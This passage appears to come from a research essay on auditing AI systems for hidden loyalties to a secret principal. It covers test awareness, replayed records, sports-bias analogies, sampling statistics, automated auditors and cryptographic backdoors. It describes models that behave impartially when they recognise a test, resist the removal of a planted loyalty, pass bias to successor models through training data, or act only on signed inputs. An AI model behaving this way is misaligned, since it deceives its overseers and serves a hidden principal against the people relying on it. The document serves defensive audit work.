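Souly and colleagues distinguish between a model suspecting a test because of the task and suspecting one because the environment is unrealistic, such as when a simulated user behaves oddly. They argue that if the same tasks also occur in real use, the model should be just as suspicious of them there, so the test still represents its real behaviour. This helps an auditor of large decisions. The system in the running example makes 1,000 of them a year, so $10 million does not by itself mark a case as a test,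 but an invented scenario far more dramatic than anything in the record might.

### Building tests from real records

The auditor can therefore make her tests more convincing by starting from real files. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user message and had a model write the next reply. They then had GPT-5.2 classify these rebuilt conversations, along with real ones and traditional tests, as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of conversations from every type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for rebuilt conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate, or at most about 14%.

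In the worst case, a model would act impartially whenever it recognised a test. An auditor would then need about 30 large decisions instead of 22 if the model recognised 14% of tests, and about 180,000 if it recognised 98.9%.

Lim and Neo got a similar result with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. They took real coding sessions and had another AI play the user for a few more turns. The models mentioned that they might be in a test in 5 of 900 continuations, compared with 1 of 100 untouched sessions. The true number for the continuations could be higher, because the count leaves out any suspicions the models didn't put into words. Another AI, asked to compare transcripts with real ones, judged the continuations real 42% of the time, the original sessions 43% of the time, and scenarios that an AI had invented from scratch 29% of the time.

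Neither study exchanged the names of parties, and any edit to a real file can make it look artificial. The auditor should also use files from the model she is auditing where she can. Li and colleagues found that the writing style of the model that produced a transcript affected how much the transcript seemed like a test, even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages.

Systems that use software tools are harder to replay, because somebody has to reproduce what the tools returned. When Williams and colleagues had an AI imitate the tools without help, another AI mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the first AI the original run, the code as it stood at the time and similar aids raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the second AI could not tell the runs apart. Probably only the system's developer or operator has such records, so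 an outside auditor needs their cooperation.

An auditor who has records of large decisions can also check directly whether the model recognises tests, by replaying those decisions unchanged and comparing the results with the original outcomes. In the running example, the principal would have won 80% of the original decisions. If the model recognised 80% of the replays as tests, he would win only 56% of all the replays. By the sample-size formula, about 70 decisions would be enough to detect this gap, and the auditor would not need to know how often the principal deserved to win.

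A gap could still come from the replay itself, which never reproduces the original conditions perfectly. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 out of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, and they attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay software and the live system. An auditor who finds a gap should therefore run the same comparison on large decisions in which the principal has no interest. If the model's answers shift there too, the replay probably caused the gap.

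## Predicting from the principal's interests where bias would appear

An auditor who wants to swap names in a case needs to know who might be favoured and in which cases favouritism would benefit them. Economists looking for hidden bias in sport first asked when bias would be worthwhile, then compared those moments with the rest. They found bias in small classes of sumo and football contests where a lot depended on the outcome, but in baseball it seemed to appear where little was at stake.

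### The eighth win in sumo

In a top-level sumo tournament in Japan, each wrestler fights 15 bouts, one a day. Wrestlers with at least eight wins are sure to rise in the rankings, and those with fewer will fall. Duggan and Levitt, in *Winning Isn't Everything* (2002), calculated that an ordinary win is worth about three places in the rankings and the eighth win about 11. They estimated that each place is worth roughly $3,000 a year, so the eighth win is worth about $33,000 and an ordinary one about $9,000. On the last day, a wrestler with seven wins therefore has much more to gain than an opponent with eight has to lose. Both can profit if the opponent loses on purpose in return for money or a later favour.

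A fixed bout can look like any other, so Duggan and Levitt looked for fixing in overall results rather than in individual bouts. They collected the results of almost every official sumo bout in the top ranks from January 1989 to January 2000, more than 32,000 in all. If the wrestlers were all equally good, 19.6% of them should have finished a tournament with seven wins and the same share with eight. The actual shares were 12.2% and 26.0%.

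They then looked at bouts in which only one wrestler had fewer than eight wins and could still reach eight. The table shows how much more often than expected that wrestler won, and what share of these bouts would have to be fixed to explain the difference.

| Day of the tournament | Extra wins | Share of bouts fixed, if fixing explains it all |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | No significant difference | |
| 12 | 5 points | 10% |
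| 13 | 11 points | 22% |
| 14 | 15 points | 28% |
| 15 | 25 points | 50% |

The share is about twice the number of extra wins because fixing turns an even chance into a certain win.

This does not show up in the average over all bouts, because every bout has one winner and one loser, so wrestlers as a group win exactly half whether or not anyone cheats. But by the sample-size formula, about 31 last-day bouts in which only one wrestler needs the win are enough to detect a tilt of 25 percentage points.

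A wrestler with more at stake may simply try harder, and that would also raise his win rate. Duggan and Levitt's best evidence against this explanation comes from the next time the same two wrestlers met. Those who had won when they needed to did about 10 points worse in that next bout than in the bouts around it. Those who had lost showed no such dip, and by the meeting after that the results were back to normal. Effort can't easily explain this, but it makes sense if the winner was returning a favour. (They thought simple kindness was unlikely too, because losing costs the opponent about $10,000.)

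Other comparisons supported the same conclusion. The extra wins disappeared when the opponent was competing for a prize and so had his own reason to win. They also disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was reporting match-fixing allegations, although the drop was statistically significant in only two of the three versions of the analysis. Two former wrestlers had also publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the accused met, the one who needed the win got it 26 percentage points more often than usual. Bouts involving a wrestler named as clean showed no significant change.

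The sumo results give an auditor choosing strata a reason to look for thresholds in what the principal wants. Buying 2% of a company's shares may cost little, but it gives control to a principal who already owns 49%. Monetary-unit sampling would rarely select that purchase, whereas an auditor who knew about the principal's existing shares could check it first.

She also needs strata in which the principal would gain nothing, because an innocent explanation often predicts a tilt in the same valuable cases. Nobody has to repay a secretly loyal AI system, so she will find no equivalent of the return bout. But in a replay she can change the principal's interest and leave the rest of the case alone, for example by stating in the file that he sold his firm last year. A model loyal to him should then stop favouring the firm, while a model that favoured it for its record of finishing on time should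 mostly continue to do so.

### Stoppage time in football

A football referee adds time at the end of a match to make up for interruptions, and has some discretion over how much. An extra minute is usually defensible, and it matters most when one goal could change the result. *Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast, 2005) therefore examined how long referees let close matches run. According to *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* (Tainsky, Mills and Winfree, 2012), the study found that referees shortened close matches when the home team was ahead and lengthened them when it was behind. The bias was stronger when the home team had more to gain from winning and when attendance was unusually high.

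An auditor who looked only at the average amount of stoppage time could easily have missed this. Suppose a referee takes off a minute whenever the home team leads by a goal and adds a minute whenever it trails by one. If the two situations are equally common, the average doesn't change. An auditor therefore has to record both what each decision was and whom it helped. An AI system that sets deadlines in lawsuits, for instance, could favour the principal by setting long deadlines when he is being sued and short ones when he is suing.

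Matches ran longer when the home team was behind and shorter when it was ahead. Time-wasting might explain the longer matches without any bias, if the leading team wastes time and the referee adds it back. But a home team that is ahead has the same reason to waste time, so this wouldn't explain why those matches ran shorter.

It is less clear whom the referees were trying to please. Garicano and his colleagues attributed the bias to pressure from the home crowd. *Favoritism under Multiple Sources of Social Pressure* revisits their result and argues that the host club may also be pressuring referees. *Favouritism and Financial Incentives* reports favouritism in close matches only before referees became professionals, which fits the idea that referees with more to lose financially are less willing to do favours.

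An auditor who finds bias in an AI system may not know whose interests it serves. If the system favours contractors from one city in close decisions, its principal could be one of the contractors, the mayor or a bank that has lent money to all of them. The auditor can justify withdrawing the system without knowing which. To predict where else it is biased, though, she has to work out which interest the decisions have in common, and test each candidate in cases where only that candidate would gain.

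### Baseball umpires and the opposite pattern

In baseball, when the batter doesn't swing, an umpire calls the pitch a strike, which helps the pitcher, or a ball, which helps the batter. In *Strike Three*, Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) found that umpires called fewer strikes for pitchers of a different race or ethnicity from their own, but mainly when the umpires were under little scrutiny.

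Their data covered 3.5 million pitches from 2004 to 2008, and umpires had to judge 1.89 million of them, according to SMU, the university where Sulaeman worked. About a third of the ballparks had QuesTec, a camera system the league used to check umpires' calls. In parks without QuesTec, minority pitchers' chance of a called strike was 0.63 points higher with an umpire of their own race than with other umpires, but in parks with it, their chance was 1.03 points lower. White pitchers showed the same reversal on a smaller scale, from 0.25 points higher to 0.33 points lower.

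A pitch's importance seemed to have the same effect as cameras. Umpires favoured pitchers of their own race only when the pitch could not end the batter's turn. *Batter Out* (University of Texas at Austin, 2007), which describes an earlier version of the research, reports that the bias also diminished at well-attended games. The bias affected pitches at the edge of the strike zone, where either call is defensible.

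If these figures are right, an auditor who ignored the cameras would have missed the bias. If monitored parks accounted for a third of the pitches, the average effect for minority pitchers was two-thirds of 0.63 minus one-third of 1.03, or about 0.08 points. Detecting a difference that small would take several million called pitches in each group, more than the whole data set contains.

Other researchers have questioned the result. Birnbaum (2010), in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*, examined the earlier version and was not convinced. Baseball Prospectus' *Caught Looking* describes two later papers that tested for bias using longer runs of data. In one, Tainsky and colleagues analysed nearly 8.3 million pitches from 1997 to 2008 and found little evidence of bias with or without cameras.

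Tainsky and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to a choice in the statistical model. The effect of the cameras on favouritism is significant if the model gives each pitcher separate baseline rates of called strikes for parks with and without cameras, but not if it gives each pitcher a single baseline. Some groups were also very small. From 2004 to 2008, Black umpires judged only about 2,550 pitches by Black pitchers, and a sample of that size can reliably reveal only differences of nearly three points or more.

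An auditor can avoid this kind of dispute by writing down her strata and her method of comparison before she sees who won. She should probably choose strata by scrutiny as well as by stakes, because a biased decision-maker in the inspection game looks for the largest gain relative to the chance of a review. In baseball, a pitch that could end the batter's turn matters more than an ordinary one, but people also watch it more closely, and that scrutiny may have outweighed the extra gain. Scrutiny is much less likely to outweigh the gain in the running example, where the stakes differ by a factor of 10,000.

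Umpires may also have been biased without seeking any gain. Sulaeman calls their bias subconscious, and people may find it easier to suppress such a bias when concentrating on an important decision. An AI model could likewise have an accidental preference that affects only routine cases. Sorting decisions by stakes and scrutiny, each high or low, gives the auditor four strata. If she divides her 5% false-alarm rate equally among them, she can test each for a 30-point tilt with about 31 decisions, or 124 in all.

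### Listing the possible principals

In sport it is obvious who gains from a decision, but an auditor of an AI system may not know who its principal is. She can still list the candidates, because every secret loyalty has a principal and only some people have both the means to instil such a loyalty and a use for it. Banerjee argues that this makes secret loyalties easier to find than goals that a model develops by accident, which could be almost anything.

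He estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals: senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, senior officials in the United States and allied governments, and the leaders of AI companies. Including everyone at those companies with technical access to training raises his estimate to between 500 and 2,000. He doesn't explain how he reached these figures, so they are best read as rough guesses. Kwon's broader list includes major corporations and terrorist groups, but he agrees that it is finite. He also warns that each name takes much more work to test than a suspected backdoor trigger, which an investigator can test simply by entering it and watching how the model responds.

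Testing many names multiplies false alarms, just as testing many classes of decisions does. If the auditor runs 25 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, an impartial system has a 72% chance of failing at least one. The auditor can again correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which gives each test a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, works even if the tests use the same scenarios and therefore tend to give false alarms together, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

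A stricter test needs more cases. For a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the z value rises from 1.96 to 3.09, and detecting a 30-point tilt with 80% power takes

n = (3.09 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.30²

or about 43 cases for each principal, compared with 22 for a single suspect.

| Possible principals | False-alarm rate of each test | Cases for each principal | Replays in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 22 | 22 |
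| 25 | 0.2% | 43 | about 1,100 |
| 500 | 0.01% | 62 | about 31,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.0025% | 71 | about 142,000 |

Testing 2,000 names instead of 25 requires only about two-thirds more cases per name, because the chance of a result falls very quickly as the result gets more extreme. Most of the extra testing comes from having more names.

These figures cover one class of situation, such as choosing between two close bids. If the auditor tests ten classes separately for each principal, she has ten times as many tests and needs a stricter limit for each. The total rises to about 14,500 replays for 25 principals and about 1.7 million for 2,000.

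She can reduce that work by screening first. Suppose she tests each of the 2,000 names on 29 cases, with a 5% false-alarm rate, and keeps the names that fail. About 100 innocent names will fail by chance. She then tests each remaining name on 63 new cases, with a 0.05% false-alarm rate. An innocent name must fail both tests to cause a false alarm, so the chance of any false alarm across all 2,000 names is still at most 5%. Each stage has 90% power, which gives 81% overall. The total is about 64,000 replays, less than half of the 142,000 needed without screening.

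Writing the scenarios will probably cost more than the computer time to run them. The auditor could use the same 71 scenarios for every name only if every principal would benefit from the same decision. But a Russian official and an AI executive share few interests, and a scenario in which a North Korean minister bids for a road contract in Ohio would look like a test. The auditor therefore needs different realistic scenarios for each kind of principal.

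If the model favours one name over the others, that may only reflect its training data about that person. Banerjee points out that the auditor can compare it with other companies' models, because someone who has tampered with one company's model has probably not tampered with all of them. If models from three companies all favour the same contractor, his reputation is a likely explanation. If only one does, and by 30 points, that model needs further investigation. This comparison stops working if one attacker has reached every company, or if one company's model becomes so much better than the rest that no other is good enough to compare with it. Banerjee thinks such a lead is more likely than not.

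### Where a lasting loyalty has to act

An auditor can sometimes predict where bias would appear without knowing who the principal is. Kwon argues that a loyalty intended for a time when AI systems hold much more power almost always has to outlast the model that carries it. A compromised model therefore has to pass its loyalty on to its successors, which it can do only by influencing how a developer trains them. The auditor can look for bias there, even though nobody could list all the other ways the model might favour the principal.

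Banerjee expects an attacker to wait until AI systems can do much of the research and training themselves. The loyalty also has to survive the developer's own training. If an attacker instils it in the ninth month of a year-long run, the remaining three months of legitimate training could remove it. The attacker would therefore have to teach the model to protect it, for example by behaving well whenever the model suspects that someone is trying to remove the loyalty. Auditors can predict this situation too, and can examine how the model behaves when it has that suspicion.

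Many decisions in training, like a choice between two close bids, can be defended either way. Suppose an AI system decides which batches of text to use in training its successor. The auditor can search for the names on her list and examine only the batches that mention them. She can also run a matched test by submitting two versions of the same article, one about a suspected principal and one about a comparable public figure, and checking whether the system treats them differently.

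Text can pass on a preference without mentioning its object. Kwon describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which researchers told one model to love the United Kingdom and had it answer ordinary questions. They removed every obvious reference to the country from the answers and used the rest to train other models, including GPT-4.1. These models also became more favourable to the United Kingdom, even when the researchers told the AI model filtering the answers exactly how the attack worked. A search for names would have missed all the answers used for training. Kwon adds that liking a country is very different from scheming on its behalf, and that nobody knows whether a full loyalty could spread in the same way.

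A principal may also not need the loyalty to last. In the running example, he gains $3 billion in the first year, whether or not the next model is loyal to him. An insider who can tamper with every new model doesn't need the old one to do it for him either. And a system that only evaluates bids has no access to its successor's training. Checks on training are therefore most useful against a principal who wants long-term power, and less useful against one who wants contracts. Kwon also notes that the AI models that monitor training may be compromised if an earlier attempt has partly succeeded.

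### When the prediction is wrong

An auditor who has identified the right principal and the right kind of decision may still find the bias in only some of her cases, because a secret loyalty has no fixed trigger. As Kwon points out, the model itself chooses when to act on the loyalty.

Suppose the model acts on its loyalty in only a third of the cases she selects. The average tilt then falls from 30 points to 10, and she needs nine times as many cases. For 25 principals, that means about 390 cases each instead of 43, or 9,700 in all. For 2,000 principals, she would need almost 1.3 million replays.

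If the model stays impartial in all the predicted cases, the auditor learns nothing about its loyalty, but the principal also loses what he would have gained from bias in those cases. That loss may be large if they were the cases that mattered most to him.

Principals can also benefit by unexpected routes. A principal who owns a supplier doesn't need his own company to win a contract if the winner will have to buy from him. He may gain more from a rival's failed merger, a delayed inspection or the choice of a technical standard. A test that only puts his name on one of two bids would detect none of these. The auditor can reduce the problem by tracing what he owns and whom he depends on, but every extra connection adds more tests. (Automated search can suggest situations that she would not have thought of.)

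People who expect bias may also change their behaviour in ways that don't show up as decisions in the principal's favour. Parsons and colleagues found that pitchers who expected an unfavourable umpire threw more pitches straight over the plate, where the umpire had less discretion but the ball was easier to hit. According to SMU's summary, the direct effect on calls was small, and this indirect effect may have mattered more. If contractors suspect that a system favours the principal, some may stop bidding against him. He would then win many contracts unopposed, and a sample of close decisions would miss the main damage.

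Finally, the principal may not be on the list. Banerjee chose his 25 with the seizure of power in mind, so a businessman who wants large contracts would probably be missing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the list omits the principal. A test with 80% power for every listed name then detects a partial system only 56% of the time. If the auditor initially put the chance of partiality at 1%, a clean result should lower it to about 0.5%, compared with 0.2% if the list were complete.

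For the system that makes a million decisions a year, the auditor could look for missing names in the record itself. She might search half of the 1,000 large decisions for parties who won surprisingly often, then test those names on the other half. This works only if the same party appears often enough, and it might never reveal a principal who gains through many different companies.

### An experiment on prediction

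Nobody can judge how well auditors predict hidden bias if the experimenters have told them, even indirectly, where it is. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson proposes experiments in which one team trains a secret loyalty into a model and another tries to detect it. The first team wins if the model passes the audit and then misbehaves once deployed. For loyalties that need no password, he suggests that neither team should fully know what situations the model will face in deployment.

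This would prevent two kinds of unrealistic success. Attackers who knew every future case could train the model to recognise only the few that mattered, and auditors who knew every case could test them all beforehand. In reality, neither an attacker who tampers with a model today nor an auditor knows exactly which contracts it will judge next year.

The experiment could use a version of the running example. An independent group would write 100 classes of decisions, show both teams 50 of them and keep the rest secret. The attackers would train the model to favour a principal, and the auditors would choose their strata. The group would then run the model on all 100 classes and measure what share of the money the model moved to the principal came from decisions in the auditors' strata. If the strata covered most of the bias in the classes the auditors had seen but little in the hidden ones,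 the auditors' method would depend on knowing the cases in advance.

Davidson also suggests letting the auditors test for the attackers' specific goal, such as loyalty to President Macron. Comparing auditors who know the principal with auditors who don't would show how much of the difficulty lies in identifying the principal and how much in predicting what the model will do for him. Davidson would also vary whether the attackers can practise against the auditors' methods. If practice helped them a lot, AI companies would have a reason to keep details of their audits secret, even from most of their own staff.

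## Searching for consequential situations that nobody has listed

An auditor who tests a list of cases learns nothing about the cases she left off. She may have missed a case because she overlooked a way for the principal to benefit, or because nobody knows yet that a kind of decision matters. She can have a computer search for such cases, or wait until events show which decisions were consequential and then go back to them.

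### Drawing more cases where failures seem likely

Many methods for measuring rare failures use importance sampling. The auditor deliberately draws too many cases of the kind where she expects failures, then gives each one a smaller weight to make up for it. If a case comes up with probability p in real use and she draws it with probability q, its weight is p / q. After n draws, her estimate of the failure rate is

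estimate = (1 / n) × (sum of p / q over the failures she found)

This is right on average for any choice of q, as long as q is not zero for a case that can fail.

Suppose for the moment that she could recognise a biased decision on sight. The system in the running example makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, of which 300 are biased, all among its 1,000 large decisions, so the failure rate is 0.03%. A random sample of 1,000 decisions would usually contain no biased ones. If she instead takes 500 of her 1,000 draws from the large decisions, about 150 of those will be biased. Each large decision is one-millionth of the year's total but has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being picked on each draw, so its weight is one-millionth divided by 1/2,000, or 0.002. Her estimate of the failure rate is then 150 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.03%. A random sample would need about 590,000 decisions to be as precise.

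Now suppose she knows about only half of the large decisions, because nobody recorded the value of the others. She takes 990 draws from the 500 she knows about and ten from everything else. About 297 of the 990 are biased, each with a weight of about 0.0005, so her estimate is 0.015%, half the true rate. She could not tell from her results that the estimate was too low, and the usual calculation would give a margin of error of about a tenth of the estimate.

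The ten other draws are meant to prevent this, but they include one of the 150 missing biased decisions in only about one audit in 670. When they do, that decision has a weight of about 100, and the estimate jumps to 10%. The estimate is correct on average over all possible audits, but that doesn't help an auditor who carries out only one. If she had drawn only from her list, even the average would be wrong.

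Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this kind of error can stay hidden. In their example, a quantity follows a bell curve, failures occur at both extremes, and the tester samples mainly from the high end. If failures begin four standard deviations above the mean and three below it, the true failure rate is about 0.14%, but she will almost certainly estimate 0.003%. They were writing about physical systems such as self-driving cars, and warned that automatic methods for choosing q can fail in the same way.

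Importance sampling also loses its advantage when every decision is defensible. The auditor then has to count how often the principal wins, and he wins half of the small decisions too. With 500 draws from each class, the estimate of his overall win rate would have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a random sample of the same total size. She has to test the suspected cases separately, so she again needs to know which cases to suspect.

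### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

A model that shows no failures in a small test may still fail in use, simply because it then handles many more queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to forecast such failures.

They start with a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer will show the behaviour they are looking for. A model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still comply once in 10,000 tries, so a query can have a measurable risk even if the first answer was harmless. They then look at the queries with the highest probabilities. The more queries one draws, the higher the highest probability gets, and they found that it rises in a regular way. If p is the highest probability expected among n queries, then

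−log p = C / nᵏ

where C and k are constants. They estimate both from the ten highest values in the test, then calculate p for a larger n.

Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. By the formula, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.7 for 10,000 and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. (They justify the formula with extreme value theory, which describes how the largest of many random values behaves, but they had to assume one of the three shapes that the theory allows.)

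To test the method, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability that any single query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would produce a harmful answer. Most of these forecasts were for one specific harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the sampled queries. Across their experiments, they forecast for sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the sample.

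An estimate within a factor of ten is impressive when the probability could be anywhere between one in a billion and one in ten. It would be too imprecise for a tilt, because 3 points and 30 differ by a factor of ten.

Measuring very small elicitation probabilities takes many runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number with importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity so that it complied with harmful requests more often, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and reweighted them to correct for the alteration. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.

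They also showed how much a single answer can miss. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer, but with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. When one request about spreading xenophobia was rephrased, the probability that another model, Phi-4, would comply rose from about one in a million to 19%.

Concentrated partiality, by contrast, is rare because large decisions are rare. When the system faces a large decision, it sides with the principal 80% of the time, so the auditor doesn't need a special method to make it do so.

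This is a problem for Jones and colleagues' first assumption, that the test queries resemble those in deployment. They extrapolate to more queries of the same kind and do not study changes in kind. A random test of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of including no large ones, and a test of 100 has a 90% chance. All the highest values would then come from small decisions, in which the system is impartial, so extrapolating from them would reveal nothing about the large ones. Replaying real conversations doesn't solve this either. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's method of doing so loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

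The second assumption is that somebody can recognise the behaviour when it occurs. In one of their tests, an answer about chlorine gas counted as harmful if it mentioned bleach. A biased decision can look defensible and contain no such word. If the auditor made "the principal wins" the target behaviour instead, the highest probabilities would come from cases where the principal had a much better bid, and those probabilities would be close to 100% even for an impartial system.

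She could instead exchange the names and measure the gap between the two versions of each case. But the forecast depends on the ten most extreme gaps, which are also the most affected by luck. Suppose an impartial model chooses each bid half the time, and she runs both versions of 1,000 cases 20 times each. The largest gap in the principal's favour would be about 50 percentage points by chance, which would look like a tilt of 25. She would need far more runs of each case, or a model that reports its probabilities. Jones and colleagues did not test their method on such gaps.

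### Learning where failures occur

An auditor who doesn't know where a system fails can train a second model to predict its failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this at DeepMind with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stay upright and a simulated car that had learned to drive. A typical humanoid fell only once in 110,000 runs, too rarely for the predictor to learn from, so they trained the predictor on earlier versions from the same training process, which fell more often.

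The search generated a batch of random starting positions, ran the one that the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. Finding a fall this way typically took 3,100 times fewer runs than random testing, and finding a crash in the driving simulator took 198 times fewer.

They also used the predictor to choose q for importance sampling. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. The gain is smaller than in the search because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every way of failing.

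The method works only if earlier versions of the model fail in ways related to how the final version fails. Testing a version saved before an attacker added the loyalty would reveal nothing about that loyalty. A version saved halfway through the attack might be more useful, if it favoured the principal more crudely or in a wider range of cases.

Training the predictor also requires examples of failure. One run is enough to show that a humanoid has fallen, but the auditor would need about 11 runs with each assignment of names to classify a single case as biased. If only one case in 1,000 is large, she would need about 22,000 runs to have a good chance of finding one biased case, and she would also get about 50 false alarms, which would leave her little to train a predictor on.

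### Automated auditors that write their own scenarios

More recent systems use language models to invent the test cases. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes using rewards to train a model to write prompts that make another model produce a certain piece of text or an answer that fits a written description. The trained model succeeded more than 80% of the time.

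This reward would mislead an auditor who is examining defensible decisions. If the description were "sides with the principal", the investigator could satisfy it by writing cases in which the principal deserves to win. An impartial model would side with the principal in every such case, and the test would wrongly count it as biased.

*ANCHOR* (2026) summarises several other automated auditors, including Petri, which tests hypotheses that researchers supply. Petri has a model generate scenarios, hold long conversations with the tested model, and imitate the tools that the tested model would use. An auditor could use Petri to test whether a model favours a certain contractor when the sums are large, but she would have to compare results across many conversations instead of having a judge score each one separately.

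Other searches are designed to produce dramatic scenarios. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), one model writes a scenario in which an agent can achieve its goal more easily by ignoring safety, and another scores the intensity of the conflict so that the scenario can be rewritten. This is a sensible way to provoke flagrant misconduct, but a mild bias shows best in ordinary cases where the decision is close. Souly and colleagues also found that dramatic scenarios make models suspect they are being tested.

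A better score for this purpose would be the gap between the system's decisions on two versions of a case with the names exchanged, measured on fresh runs. Even this score would give the search little guidance. If the system is impartial up to $1 million and biased above it, raising the stakes from $1,000 to $10,000 leaves the gap at zero, with no sign that raising them further would reveal a bias. The search would work better if the bias grew gradually with the stakes.

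The search may also keep returning to familiar situations. *The Shadow Self* (2026) reports that scenarios written by models tend to follow a few patterns, even when the models generate text more randomly. The researchers avoided this by assembling scenarios from separate components, such as the agent's role, its tools and its memory. An auditor could similarly combine 20 types of decision, ten kinds of party and five levels of stakes into 1,000 classes. Testing all of them for a 30-point tilt would take about 67,000 cases, the same as for any other list of 1,000 classes.

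Varying the test prompts seems to help. *AuditBench* (2026), which tested auditing tools on 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, found that the best tools used auxiliary models to generate diverse prompts. But some tools that worked well by themselves did not help an automated auditor that had to decide how to use them.

An auditor can also change one feature of a scenario at a time. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) measured how 12 features of the environment affected unsanctioned behaviour in 23 models. Six of the features were strategic and six were not, and each group explained about the same amount of the behaviour. So a model whose choices change when the stakes rise may not have a strategic reason. The auditor can check whether the change favours the principal and disappears when the principal has no interest in the outcome.

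Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can find behaviour that is too rare ever to occur in practice. When a search finds a bias, the auditor should therefore check how often similar cases appear in the real record. Jones and colleagues also note that optimisation can miss behaviour by searching in the wrong places.

### What no amount of querying can find

An attacker can also defeat the search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a classifier can plant behaviour in it that no efficient tester can find by querying it. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of cryptography depends on them.

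A bank might buy a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier who has built in a check for a digital signature, which is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The classifier treats part of each application as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the supplier wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. To find an application on which the classifier misbehaves, the bank would have to forge a signature. Complete access to the classifier might let the bank notice the signature check, but it would not help the bank find such an application.

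For some simple networks with one hidden layer, the researchers showed how to hide the tampering even from someone with the weights and the training data, though those proofs rely on additional assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. They left open whether such backdoors would survive the further training that networks usually go through.

The theorem covers behaviour that depends on a secret key and almost never appears in ordinary data, so it does not show that all concentrated partiality is undetectable. The system in the running example needs no key and is partial in one ordinary decision out of a thousand, so an auditor who tests 22 large decisions has a good chance of detecting it.

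An attacker could combine the two, however. Suppose the system favours only large bids whose wording contains a hidden signature that only the principal's staff can produce. Exchanging the names would not expose this, because the signature stays with the bid, and the same bid wins under either name as if it were simply better. But the principal would still win 80% of his large decisions, and a sample of the real record would show it as before, because the theorem limits only what an auditor can discover with queries she writes herself.

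She could also have another model paraphrase both bids before replaying the decision, which would probably destroy the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a similar defence, in which the user adds random noise to each input and averages the results. This defence works if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it.

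Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that a defender's ability to find a hidden rule also depends on how the attacker installed it. An attacker who can only add labelled examples to the training data relies on the model to learn the rule from them. If the model can learn it, a defender with access to the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models, a secret rule that was too hard for a defender to recover was also too hard for the attacker to install.

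The defender still needs examples she knows to be triggered, and a defensible decision isn't labeled as triggered or not. Kaneko notes that in practice these examples come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from analysis after an incident.

### Returning to decisions that proved consequential

Sometimes nobody can tell at the time that a decision matters. A system might choose between two suppliers of a $1,000 part that becomes standard across an industry three years later. An auditor can examine such a decision properly only if somebody has kept the complete input, the output, the results of any tools the system used, and the exact version of the model with its settings. With only a list of the chosen suppliers, she could count how often each was chosen but could not rerun the decisions. Neither the system nor anyone who might be its principal should be able to alter these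 records.

Epidemiologists use case-control studies to investigate rare outcomes. They start with patients who already have a disease, find similar people who don't, and compare their pasts, so they don't have to follow a million healthy people. In an audit, the cases are decisions that proved consequential, and the controls are decisions that looked similar at the time but proved inconsequential. The auditor matches them by type of decision, date, model version and recorded value, then compares how often the principal won in each group.

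The controls take the place of a known fair rate, so detecting a 30-point tilt takes about 44 cases and 44 controls. Controls are usually plentiful, and using more of them reduces the number of cases needed. With four controls for each case, detecting the same tilt takes about 27 cases and 109 controls.

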